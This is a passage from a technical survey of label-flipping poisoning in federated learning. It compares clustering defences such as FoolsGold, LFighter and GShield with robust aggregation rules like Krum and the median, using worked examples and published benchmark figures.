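A server that excludes the most unusual updates would therefore fail here, and it could instead remove honest clients that hold rare classes. Jebreel and colleagues' defence compares the clusters that most strongly affect the same output neuron and excludes the smaller one. This works only if there are fewer malicious clients than honest clients that hold the target class. Another option is to exclude nobody, because plain averaging can do better than robust rules on very uneven data. Peng and colleagues proved this,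 and *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found the same for networks without a central server.

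## Finding malicious clients by clustering their updates

Clustering defences try to identify malicious updates without seeing any training data, so that the server can leave them out of the average. They rely on the last layer, where honest and malicious clients push the source and target neurons in opposite directions. Malicious updates should therefore form their own group. The server must find the groups and then decide which one is malicious.

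### Plotting the source neuron

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed a simple procedure alongside their attack experiments. The server starts from a class that it suspects of being the source class and does the following:

1. For each client that took part in a round, compute how far the client's parameters moved from the shared model.
2. Keep only the parameters of the suspected source neuron.
3. Add the result to a list that covers many rounds.
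4. Standardize the list, so that each parameter has a mean of zero and a variance of one.
5. Reduce each entry to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the entries vary most.
6. Plot the entries as points and look for a separate cluster.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 2% to 20% malicious clients, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster in every plot. They were separate even with one malicious client in 50, probably because the list pools many rounds. Five clients in each of 190 rounds give 950 points, about 19 of them from the malicious client. A single round would contain at most one malicious point among five. The two groups stayed apart even though all updates change as the model learns, which could have made the pooled groups overlap.

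The server usually doesn't know the source class, so it must repeat the procedure for every class. CIFAR-10 needs ten plots and a dataset with 100 classes needs 100, although each plot covers all possible target classes. This takes little computation, but the published algorithm ends with the plot and has no rule for deciding which points are malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues report no detection rates, and all their tests used IID data. If classes are unevenly distributed across clients, the plot could easily be misleading, because an honest client with no dog images can look like an attacker.

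### Penalizing clients that resemble one another

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) had automated the decision two years earlier with FoolsGold, a method they introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. FoolsGold targets sybils, which are fake clients that one attacker registers in large numbers. The researchers trained a digit classifier on ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. One sybil that labelled its 1s as 7s achieved an attack success rate of 36%, and two achieved 96%, because they outnumbered the only honest client with 1s.

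FoolsGold doesn't divide clients into groups. It reduces the weight of any client whose updates closely resemble those of another client:

1. Add up each client's output-layer updates over all rounds so far.
2. For each pair of clients *i* and *j*, compute the cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ of their totals. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.
3. Find each client's closest match, $v_i = \max_j cs_{ij}$.
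4. "Pardon" honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If $v_j > v_i$, multiply $cs_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$.
5. Set $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$ and divide all these values by the largest one.
6. Replace each value by $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1, and use it as the client's weight.

The α in these steps is a client's weight, not the Dirichlet parameter. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to both. Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.98, or about 0.09. The honest client then gets a value of 0.91, and each sybil gets 0.02. After the last two steps, the honest client's weight is 1 and each sybil's is 0.

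Adding more sybils does not help the attacker, because each new one closely resembles the others. In Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold stopped 990 sybils when there were only ten honest clients. It performed worst against a single malicious client, which has no other attacker to resemble. In one such test, on network traffic, it penalized an honest client for resembling the attacker.

Honest clients with similar data also send similar updates. Suppose nobody attacks, and the highest similarity to another client is 0.95 for some clients and 0.98 for the rest. Without pardoning, their values are 0.05 and 0.02, which become 1 and 0.4 after division by the largest. The final weights are 1 and 0.09, so a difference of only 0.03 in similarity almost removes the second group from training.

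Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold while varying how much the clients' data overlapped, up to fully IID, and the attack success rate stayed below 1% on digits and on photographs of faces. They argue that random batches make honest updates differ enough to be told apart from malicious ones. But when Jebreel and colleagues tested IID digits with 100 clients, recall of the source class collapsed with FoolsGold and the attack success rate approached 100%.

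Differences in the experiments may explain this. Fung and colleagues' digit clients normally took one training step on 50 images per round, which makes updates noisy. Jebreel and colleagues' clients made three passes over about 600 images, which averages out much of the noise. Their experiment also had 100 clients, rather than ten honest ones, so each client was more likely to have a close match.

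The differing results for one class per client are easier to explain. Fung and colleagues gave each class to exactly one honest client, so no two honest clients were alike. Jebreel and colleagues gave each digit to about ten clients, and FoolsGold penalized whole groups of them. FoolsGold did better on IID CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied, but much worse on CIFAR-10 when the data were moderately uneven.

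### LFighter

LFighter, the defence by Jebreel and colleagues, looks at only two output neurons and finds them without a search over classes. For IID or moderately uneven data, the server does the following in each round:

1. Divide each client's change in parameters by the learning rate and reverse its sign, to get an approximate gradient.
2. For each output neuron, measure the length of every client's gradient and add up the lengths. The two neurons with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
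3. Keep only the gradients of these two neurons and divide the clients into two clusters with k-means. This method places two centres, assigns each client to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its clients and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. For each client, find the largest angle between its gradient and that of any other client in its cluster. Average these angles within each cluster.
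5. Multiply each cluster's average by its share of the clients. Exclude the cluster with the lower score and combine the other updates with FedAvg.

In symbols, with *n* clients in the round and an angle $\theta_{ij}$ between clients *i* and *j*, the score of a cluster *C* is

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{|C|}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \max_{j \in C} \theta_{ij}$$

A cluster gets a low score if it is small or if its members' updates point in nearly the same direction. Jebreel and colleagues use the largest angle between updates because they expect even the two most different attackers to have more similar updates than two honest clients do.

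Suppose k-means has split five clients into two clusters, with A and B in one and C, D and E in the other. The angle between A and B is 10°, so both have a maximum of 10° and their cluster scores 2/5 × 10 = 4. In the other cluster, the angles are 40° between C and D, 50° between C and E, and 60° between D and E. The maxima for C, D and E are therefore 50°, 60° and 60°, which average 56.7°, and the cluster scores 3/5 × 56.7 = 34. The server excludes A and B, whose cluster has the lower score.

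The two factors can also pull in opposite directions, as in these invented cases with 20 clients:

| Malicious clients | Their average angle | Honest clients | Their average angle | Malicious score | Honest score | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30° | 12 | 70° | 12 | 42 | Malicious |
| 12 | 30° | 8 | 70° | 18 | 28 | Malicious |
| 15 | 30° | 5 | 70° | 22.5 | 17.5 | Honest |
| 8 | 70° | 12 | 30° | 28 | 18 | Honest |

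The server can thus discard a tight malicious cluster even when it is the majority, or keep a scattered one that is the minority and average only malicious updates for that round. It always discards a cluster with a single member, because the cluster's angle is zero, whether that client is an attacker or an honest client with unusual data.

### The version for one class per client

When each client holds a single class, the clients form one cluster per class, so two clusters are too few. For this case, LFighter uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without being given the number of groups in advance. Points that belong to no group are treated as outliers.

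The server picks the two largest output neurons separately for each client and runs HDBSCAN on their gradients, with a minimum of two clients per cluster. It then averages the output-layer gradients within each cluster and notes which neuron has the longest average gradient. This should be the neuron of the class that the cluster's labels name. If two clusters share the same neuron, one of them probably contains honest clients with that class and the other contains attackers who use it as a false label. The server excludes the smaller of the two, along with all outliers. (The printed pseudocode marks the larger cluster as malicious, but this is evidently a slip, since the text says the opposite.)

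Excluding outliers lets the server catch a lone attacker, but it may also exclude honest clients that hold rare classes. If only one client holds a class, no other client can form a cluster with it, and the server would probably discard its updates in every round. In the setting that Fung and colleagues used, with one honest client per class, LFighter might exclude all the honest clients.

### LFighter's results with up to half the clients malicious

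Jebreel and colleagues tested their defence with 10% to 50% malicious clients. The attackers relabelled handwritten 7s as 1s, dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, and positive reviews as negative in IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews. The digit experiments used 100 clients, and those on the other datasets used 20.

On IID digits, almost every method worked with up to 40% attackers, but only LFighter and Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule, still worked at 50%. On IID CIFAR-10, LFighter removed every attacker and kept every honest client, even with 50% attackers. With moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 1), LFighter was the only method that stayed reliable on CIFAR-10. With one digit per client, LFighter excluded no honest clients. On the film reviews, FoolsGold did about as well as LFighter. A review has only two possible labels, so the whole output layer is relevant to the attack and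 LFighter gains nothing from selecting neurons.

Most of these results appear as plots and averages over the last ten rounds. The exact figures concern stability. They are coefficients of variation, that is, the standard deviation of source-class recall during training divided by its mean:

| Data | No attack, plain average | No attack, LFighter | 40%, plain average | 40%, LFighter | 50%, plain average | 50%, LFighter |
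|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Digits, moderately uneven | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Digits, one class per client | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Film reviews, IID | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

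In most rows, LFighter kept recall nearly as steady with 40% attackers as without an attack. The exception is moderately uneven digits, where recall was hardly steadier than under the plain average. At 50%, the figures for IID digits and IID CIFAR-10 almost doubled. With two equal clusters, only the angles distinguish attackers from honest clients, and the server may have excluded the wrong cluster in some earlier rounds. An average over the last ten rounds would not show this.

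These results come from the developers' own tests, which used one pair of classes per dataset. Researchers with a rival defence later got weaker results with this method on uneven data.

### Splitting the clients when nobody attacks

Two-way k-means always returns two clusters, so LFighter excludes at least one client in every round, even if all clients are honest. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to k-means defences in general.

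Clustering defences can do little harm when there are no attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' own runs without attackers, an older k-means defence called DPFLA reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.0% for the plain average. LFighter's recall on CIFAR-10 was also as steady as the plain average's when nobody attacked. This makes sense with IID data, because leaving out some clients for a round is much like drawing a smaller sample of them.

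Clustering is riskier when classes are unevenly distributed across clients, because k-means is then likely to separate out the clients with an unusual mix of classes. If the same few clients hold most of the examples of a class and the server excludes them every round, the model may hardly learn that class. An operator could mistake the resulting low recall for a successful attack.

*GShield* tries to avoid forced exclusions after an initial period. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, assume that the first few rounds contain no attackers. In these "safe rounds", the server computes the cosine similarities between clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that cluster. From then on, it accepts a client with similarity score $s_i$ only if

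$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where *z* is a fixed threshold. If every client passes, the server excludes nobody. The test also works in both directions, so it can reject clients that are suspiciously similar as well as those that are too different.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on 50 clients with fairly uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), half of them taking part in each round. They compared it with three robust aggregation rules and with FLAME, which clusters whole models, limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise. With 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, source-class recall was:

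| Dataset | Best of the four other methods | GShield |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 59.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 87.3% | 97.9% |

The comparison includes neither LFighter nor the plain average, and the paper's text doesn't always match its tables. For example, the text reports a 412% improvement on Fashion-MNIST at this fraction of malicious clients, but the table shows a gain of 3.5 points over the best alternative.

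The experiment also guaranteed the main assumption, that no malicious clients take part in the safe rounds, by having them join only afterward. A real attacker who flips labels before training begins is present from the first round, so its updates could become part of the baseline. The baseline may also go out of date, since honest clients' gradients change as the model learns, while μ and σ stay fixed.

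Zhang and colleagues' own defence, EnCAgg, replaces the clean start with at least two clients that the server knows to be honest. It reduces the gradients to two dimensions with PCA and groups them with DBSCAN, another density-based method. EnCAgg uses the distances between the known honest clients to set the radius within which DBSCAN treats points as neighbours. It then accepts the cluster that contains those clients, or lies closest to them, as honest. Honest clients with unusual data may fall outside this cluster, so a small neural network generates artificial points around its edge. When DBSCAN runs again, these points can connect some of the outlying clients to the cluster. The server leaves the artificial points out of the average.

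EnCAgg uses the known clients to identify the honest cluster, so it can work even when most clients are malicious. With 60% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, EnCAgg kept accuracy above 80%, while DPFLA fell below 18%. Without attackers, EnCAgg reached 81.6%, about half a percentage point below plain averaging.

However, these attackers sent crafted updates, and Zhang and colleagues did not test label flipping. EnCAgg applies PCA to the whole gradient, and when Jebreel and colleagues plotted a ResNet-18's gradients this way, the label-flipping updates blended in with the honest ones. EnCAgg might therefore miss label flipping in a large network, unless it used only the last layer's gradient.

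Density-based clustering can still exclude honest clients. Rahman and colleagues tested FLAME with 40% of clients swapping neighbouring labels. FLAME caught every attacker on IID CIFAR-10 but also excluded 8% of the honest clients. With moderately uneven data, it caught only 42% of the attackers and excluded 17% of the honest clients.

### Recognizing the malicious cluster

After clustering correctly separates malicious clients from honest ones, the server still has to choose which cluster to exclude. DPFLA excludes the smaller one, which fails when attackers are the majority. LFighter also considers density, which helps if the attackers' updates are more alike than those of honest clients. Jebreel and colleagues saw this pattern in most of their plots, and it is plausible when attackers all flip the same pair of labels and hold similar data.

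The assumption that malicious updates are more alike than honest ones is less plausible if the honest clients are nearly identical or the attackers differ. When data are uneven, one malicious client may have many images to relabel and another almost none. Attackers can also differ on purpose. Fung and colleagues describe two sybils that add the same random noise to their updates with opposite signs. The noise cancels in the average, so the attack keeps its strength, but the two updates no longer look alike. Against LFighter, this would increase the angles within the malicious cluster and so raise its score. This method requires crafted updates, but attackers who only change labels could get some of the same effect by flipping different shares of their data.

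A server with its own labelled data can avoid guessing which clients are malicious from the size and density of clusters. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server runs each client's model on trusted images and records its loss. K-means then splits the losses into a low group and a high group, using the lowest and highest losses as the starting centres. The server averages only the models in the low group.

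They tested this with ten clients and IID data. Five of the clients permuted all their labels from round 15 onwards. Average accuracy after that point was:

| Dataset | No attack, plain average | No attack, loss clustering | Attack, plain average | Attack, loss clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 67.0% | 31.8% | 64.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 88.9% | 38.2% | 88.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 98.5% | 36.7% | 98.4% |

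The defence worked at a malicious fraction where cluster size could not show which cluster was malicious, and forcing a split did almost no harm when there were no attackers. However, the test conditions favoured the defence. On CIFAR-10, the server had 5,000 trusted images, as many as each client. The attackers also permuted all the labels, which raises a model's loss on every class. Relabelling only dogs would raise the loss mainly on that class and be harder to detect.

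Uneven data are a more serious problem, because an honest client that has no examples of several classes can return a model with a high loss on those classes. Kritharakis and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Several class pairs and few attackers

LFighter examines only two neurons per round, which suits attackers who all flip the same pair of classes. But four of 20 clients might relabel dogs as cats while another four relabel trucks as automobiles. If the server selects the dog and cat neurons, the truck attackers look much like honest clients and their updates enter the average. As the damage to trucks grows, the truck and automobile neurons may come to have the largest gradients. The server would then exclude the truck attackers but readmit the dog attackers, because LFighter decides whom to exclude afresh in each round.

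Attackers who permute all the labels are easier to find in this respect, because they disturb every output neuron and clustering can use any two. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, LFighter still caught every attacker with IID data when the attackers swapped five pairs of labels at once.

Choosing the right neurons may also be difficult when there are very few attackers. The gradient lengths that Jebreel and colleagues measured on one CIFAR-10 client allow a rough estimate. If the length is spread evenly within each group of neurons, they imply the following averages per neuron:

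| | Source and target neurons | Other eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Malicious client | 45.6 | 23.3 |
| Average with 1 malicious client in 20 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Average with 4 malicious clients in 20 | 22.3 | 20.3 |

With one attacker in 20, the source and target neurons would not stand out, and the server could cluster the clients by two unrelated classes. This estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic, because an attack also increases the honest clients' errors on the affected neurons. Jebreel and colleagues found those neurons to be the largest throughout training when 10% of clients were malicious, but they tested no fraction between 0 and 10%. Choosing the wrong classes would matter less at such low fractions than at higher ones, because so few attackers do limited damage.

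### Choosing a procedure for the data

LFighter also requires the server to know whether to use k-means or HDBSCAN. Jebreel and colleagues suggest three ways to find out, each with a drawback:

- The server can plot the gradients in two dimensions and look at the shape of the clusters, but someone must then interpret the plot.
- It can ask clients which classes they hold. This reveals something about private data, and malicious clients can lie.
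- It can check the signs of the bias gradients. A client with a single class should have a negative gradient for that class and positive ones for all others. The signs are less clear for clients that hold several classes in uneven amounts.

If the server used k-means when each client has data from only one class, the split might separate the honest clients with one digit from everyone else. Their updates are similar and their cluster is small, so they would get the lower score and the model would not learn to recognize that digit.

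Many real federations probably fall between the two procedures, with clients that each hold a few classes in very different amounts. Jebreel and colleagues tested IID data, moderately uneven data and single-class clients, but nothing between the last two. Nguyen and colleagues recommend filtering label-flipping clients more cautiously when data are non-IID. They suggest that strongly uneven data may require a trusted signal, such as validation on a small dataset held by the server.

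## What robust aggregation rules do to flipped updates

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation that limits how far a few unusual updates can move the result. Unlike a clustering defence, it mostly doesn't require the server to identify which clients are malicious. Researchers designed most of these rules for "Byzantine" clients, which may send the server any numbers. The rules protect less well against label-flipping clients, whose updates come from real training.

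### The rules and what each must know

In each round, the server receives updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ from *n* clients, of which *f* are malicious. The *j*-th parameter in client *k*'s update is $\Delta_k[j]$. Every rule below turns these *n* updates into one, which the server adds to the shared model.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle of the *n* values:

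$$\text{median}(\Delta_1[j], \dots, \Delta_n[j])$$

For a model with 11 million parameters, the server computes 11 million medians, one for each parameter, and the combined result usually matches no single client's update. The median has no settings to tune, but it requires that most clients be honest.

The trimmed mean sorts the *n* values of each parameter, drops the *b* smallest and the *b* largest, and averages the rest:

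$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} \Delta_{(i)}[j]$$

where $\Delta_{(i)}[j]$ is the *i*-th smallest value. The server must choose *b*, which should be at least *f*. With *b* = 0 the rule is the plain average, and with the largest possible *b* it is the median. In a federation of four clients, as *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out, trimming one value at each end already gives the median.

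Krum selects one client's whole update. It scores each client by the squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The lowest score wins, on the theory that honest updates lie close together. The server must state *f* in advance, and Krum's guarantee requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3. Four clients with *f* = 1 are enough to compute the scores but too few for the guarantee.

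Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so the server must also choose how many to keep. The rule has two versions. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rank the clients once and keep those with the lowest scores. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead select one update, remove it from the pool, and score the remaining ones again.

Norm bounding shortens any update whose length exceeds a threshold τ and then takes the plain average:

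$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

The server has to set τ. One method uses the median length of past updates, but *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that this method does much worse on non-IID data.

Centered clipping limits each update's distance from a reference *v*, normally the result of the previous round:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (\Delta_k - v) \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k - v\|}\right)$$

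Centered clipping can limit a short update that points in an unusual direction. It needs a value for the clipping radius τ, and it assumes that clients send a running average of their recent gradients, which makes honest updates less noisy.

The requirements on *f* apply to the clients in a round, not to the whole federation, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses. Krum can tolerate one malicious client in a round of five. If the server draws five clients from 50 and ten of the 50 are malicious, about 26% of rounds contain two or more.

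### Two examples with one parameter

An example with one parameter, the bias of the "dog" neuron, is enough to show when the rules work. There are ten clients, one of them malicious. The numbers below are gradients, so a negative value raises the model's score for "dog".

In the IID example, the model gives dog images a probability of 0.8. The nine honest clients send −0.2 and the attacker sends +0.8. The mean is −0.1, half the honest value, while the median is −0.2.

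In the uneven example, two honest clients hold nearly all the honest dog images and send −1. The other seven have no dog images and send +0.1, because the model sometimes predicts a dog where there is none. The attacker again sends +0.8.

In the table, the trimmed mean drops one value at each end, and Multi-Krum ranks the clients once and keeps nine. Both clipping rules use τ = 0.5, and centered clipping starts from the honest mean.

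| Rule | IID example | Uneven example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest clients | −0.2 | −0.144 |
| Plain mean of all clients | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.2 | −0.0375 |
| Centered clipping | −0.15 | −0.023 |
| Norm bounding | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| Multi-Krum | −0.2 | +0.056 |
| Krum | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Median | −0.2 | +0.1 |

With IID data, every rule improves on the plain mean, and four of them remove the attack completely. If the median always returned the honest gradient, the model's probability for a clear dog would rise to 1 instead of settling at 0.9, and ambiguous images would keep their correct predictions. But the plain mean also classifies clear images correctly in this idealized setting.

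With uneven data, the plain mean comes at least as close to the honest mean as any other rule. The median is +0.1, which lowers the score for "dog", while the honest mean would raise it. The attacker doesn't cause this. The median of the nine honest values is also +0.1, because seven of those clients have no dogs in their data and only two do.

Multi-Krum fails differently: it drops an honest client with dogs and keeps the attacker. With *f* = 1, each client's score is the sum of the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum drops the client with the highest score. A client that sends +0.1 has six identical neighbours and one at a squared distance of 0.49, so it scores 0.49. The attacker scores 7 × 0.49 = 3.43. An honest client with dogs has one identical neighbour and six at a squared distance of 1.21, so it scores 7.26.

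Norm bounding fails because the honest clients with dogs in their data have the longest updates. A bound of 0.5 shortens their updates from 1 to 0.5, but shortens the attacker's update only from 0.8 to 0.5.

### Updates of ordinary size

The attacker looks easy to find in the IID example because there is only one parameter and all honest clients have the same value for it. A real network has millions of parameters, and their values differ between honest clients.

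Norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a threshold, can miss flipped updates. When Jebreel and colleagues trained one client both honestly and with flipped labels, the two updates were almost equally long, so almost any threshold would shorten both or neither.

Flipped updates can be more conspicuous than this. The attacker that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested lengthens its update with extra flipped data, adjusting the amount to the server's rule so that the update does harm without triggering the rule. An attacker who only relabels the data already on a phone has no extra data to adjust.

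Krum can fail to exclude flipped updates because it measures distance over the whole model. Jebreel and colleagues' two updates were about 25 times as far apart over the whole model as in the output layer alone. Krum squares distances, so the output layer contributed only 0.16% of the squared distance. Random differences between honest clients' updates in the other layers can easily outweigh that contribution.

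The median avoids this dilution because it handles each parameter separately. Its weakness is the spread among honest values. Suppose honest values of a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and 40% of clients are malicious, with the same spread around a different centre. The two rules then move away from the honest centre by these amounts:

| Distance between the two centres | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
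|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.4σ | 0.39σ |
| 3σ | 1.2σ | 0.92σ |
| 10σ | 4σ | 0.97σ |
| 1,000σ | 400σ | 0.97σ |

The median withstands an attacker who sends enormous numbers far better than the mean does. But if flipped labels move a parameter by no more than the normal variation between honest clients, the median shifts almost exactly as much as the mean. A correct guarantee against arbitrary messages can therefore still be of little use against flipped labels.

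### Small and large models

The most direct comparison of these rules comes from Jebreel and colleagues' tests of LFighter. On IID handwritten digits, with a network of about 22,000 parameters, the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum gave nearly complete protection with up to 40% attackers. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's simplicity, which makes each honest update a good estimate of the honest average. The plain average also did well, so there was little damage to prevent.

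The median and trimmed mean failed when half the clients were malicious. The middle value then lies between the honest and malicious values, and there is no way to determine which end to trim.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, all three rules got steadily worse as the share of attackers grew, even with IID data. Jebreel and colleagues published these accuracies only as plots, but they did tabulate how much source-class recall varied during training. The figures are coefficients of variation, so a lower number means steadier recall. With 40% attackers they were:

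| Data | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Digits, moderately uneven | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Film reviews, IID | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Recall always zero |

Multi-Krum was the steadiest rule on IID digits, where it matched the 0.11 of a model trained without attackers. On the film reviews, the model it produced classified no positive reviews correctly in any round. Multi-Krum's guarantee allows up to *f* = 8 attackers among 20 clients (40%), and the number of attackers was within that limit. The guarantee also assumes that honest updates lie close together, and the film review model has about 12 million parameters in which they can differ.

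Neither the median nor the trimmed mean was steadier than the plain average on CIFAR-10, which fits the plots. Both were somewhat steadier on the film reviews, so they can sometimes be useful even with a large model. Steadiness is an imperfect measure, though, because a model can perform badly throughout training and still be steady.

Jebreel and colleagues attribute the failures to model size, since these rules use the whole update. This explains Multi-Krum's results better than those of the median and trimmed mean, which never compare whole updates. For these two, Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If each parameter is off by the same small amount, going from 22,000 parameters to 11 million makes the error vector about 22 times as long. CIFAR-10's more varied images may also contribute to the failures,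 since the experiments changed the dataset and the model together.

The type of flip may also matter. Jebreel and colleagues' attackers relabelled only dogs, whereas Rahman and colleagues' attackers swapped labels in all ten classes. Against the all-class attack, both the median and Multi-Krum clearly beat the plain average on IID CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers. Swapping every label changes all ten output neurons and probably more of the earlier layers, so the malicious updates should lie further from the honest ones.

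The rules did worst when each client held a single digit. Only ten of the 100 clients had the attacked digit, 7, so the attacker percentages presumably refer to those ten. At 20% attackers, the coefficient of variation of Multi-Krum's recall was 14.14, the square root of 200. Over 200 rounds of training, the coefficient can be that high only if recall was above zero in exactly one round. At 30% attackers and above, recall was zero in every round. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the attack affected the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum less than other methods in this setting.

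The median had an attack success rate of 0% in most of the single-digit tests, but its accuracy was poor. A model that never outputs "7" misclassifies every 7, yet its attack success rate is still zero if it labels none of them "1".

### The cost when nobody attacks

An operator who uses a robust rule pays for it in every round, whether or not there are attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this cost on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients:

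| Rule | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum's loss of almost 40 points is unsurprising. If the server draws 25 clients with about 50 images each, as in that study's main experiments, Krum discards 24 updates and moves the shared model towards what one client learned from about 50 images. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages many updates, and it loses almost nothing.

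The trimmed mean's perfect result may be misleading. In that study, the rule removes as many values at each end as there are malicious clients in the round, so without an attack it removes none and is the same as the plain average. A real server wouldn't have that count, so it would have to trim some values as a precaution. The same problem may affect Jebreel and colleagues' results. When each client held one digit and there were no attackers, the trimmed mean and the plain average both had a coefficient of variation of 0.27, while the median's was 2.50.

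This last figure reflects the same effect as the uneven example, on a larger scale. Ninety of the 100 clients had no 7s, so the median of the "7" neuron's gradients nearly always came from clients that were lowering its score. The model hardly learned to recognize a 7, even though no attacker was present.

The simplest rules may be enough for a large service with few attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that deployed applications use only plain averaging. They tested robust rules with 1% malicious clients, ten times the share they consider realistic for data poisoning, and the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most tests. Norm bounding protected the model about as well as more complicated rules did. But the tests measured only overall accuracy, which can hide an attack on one class.

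### Benchmarks from 2025

Later comparisons give a mixed picture, partly because few of them report label flipping separately. Zhang and colleagues averaged each rule's results over seven data-poisoning attacks, one of which was label flipping and six of which were backdoors. These are the averages over IID and non-IID data (α = 0.5), with one local step per round and with several:

| Rule | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
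|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.7% | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| Norm bounding | 75.6% | 54.5% | 70.8% |
| Centered clipping | 74.1% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 62.2% | 69.8% |
| Median | 42.4% | 54.5% | 73.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 61.8% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum against data poisoning, but Jebreel and colleagues' results on large models suggest the opposite. The backdoor attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark probably account for much of the difference. Several of them multiply the malicious update by a large factor, which makes it easy for a distance-based rule to reject. Label flipping was a weak attack in the benchmark, with an average success rate of 9.1% on CIFAR-10 across all defences, compared with 74.2% for the strongest backdoor.

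Krum had a low attack success rate but also low accuracy. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with one local step per round, it reached 44.6% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the plain average and 69.5% for the median.

Accuracy was lower still on more uneven data. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested nine rules on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 against seven attacks, including one that changed each label to the next class. Krum's accuracy averaged 26% to 28% across the attacks, lower than the median's. They explain that honest updates form several groups when clients hold different classes. Krum may then jump between groups from round to round, or choose an attacker's update that lies in the middle.

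One proposed rule is meant to make honest updates easier to compare. It finds the main directions in which the shared model has moved in past rounds, applies Krum to the part of each update that lies along those directions, and rejects any update whose remaining part is too large. This helped against some crafted updates but gave no consistent advantage against label flipping, because flipped updates lay along the same directions as honest ones.

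Krum can be unreliable even on easy data if there are too many attackers. In experiments by Kritharakis and colleagues, where five of ten clients permuted all their labels, the accuracy of Krum and Multi-Krum fluctuated sharply on handwritten digits. Average accuracy on digits and Fashion-MNIST fell to nearly half of its normal level. Krum's guarantee requires at least 13 clients when five are attackers. With *f* = 5 and ten clients, Krum compares each update with its three nearest neighbours, and the honest and malicious groups are both large enough to supply them. Krum therefore selects an update from whichever group is more tightly clustered in that round. If the model were right about nearly everything after Krum selected an honest update and wrong about nearly everything after it selected a malicious one, its accuracy would average about half.

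### Mixing updates before aggregation

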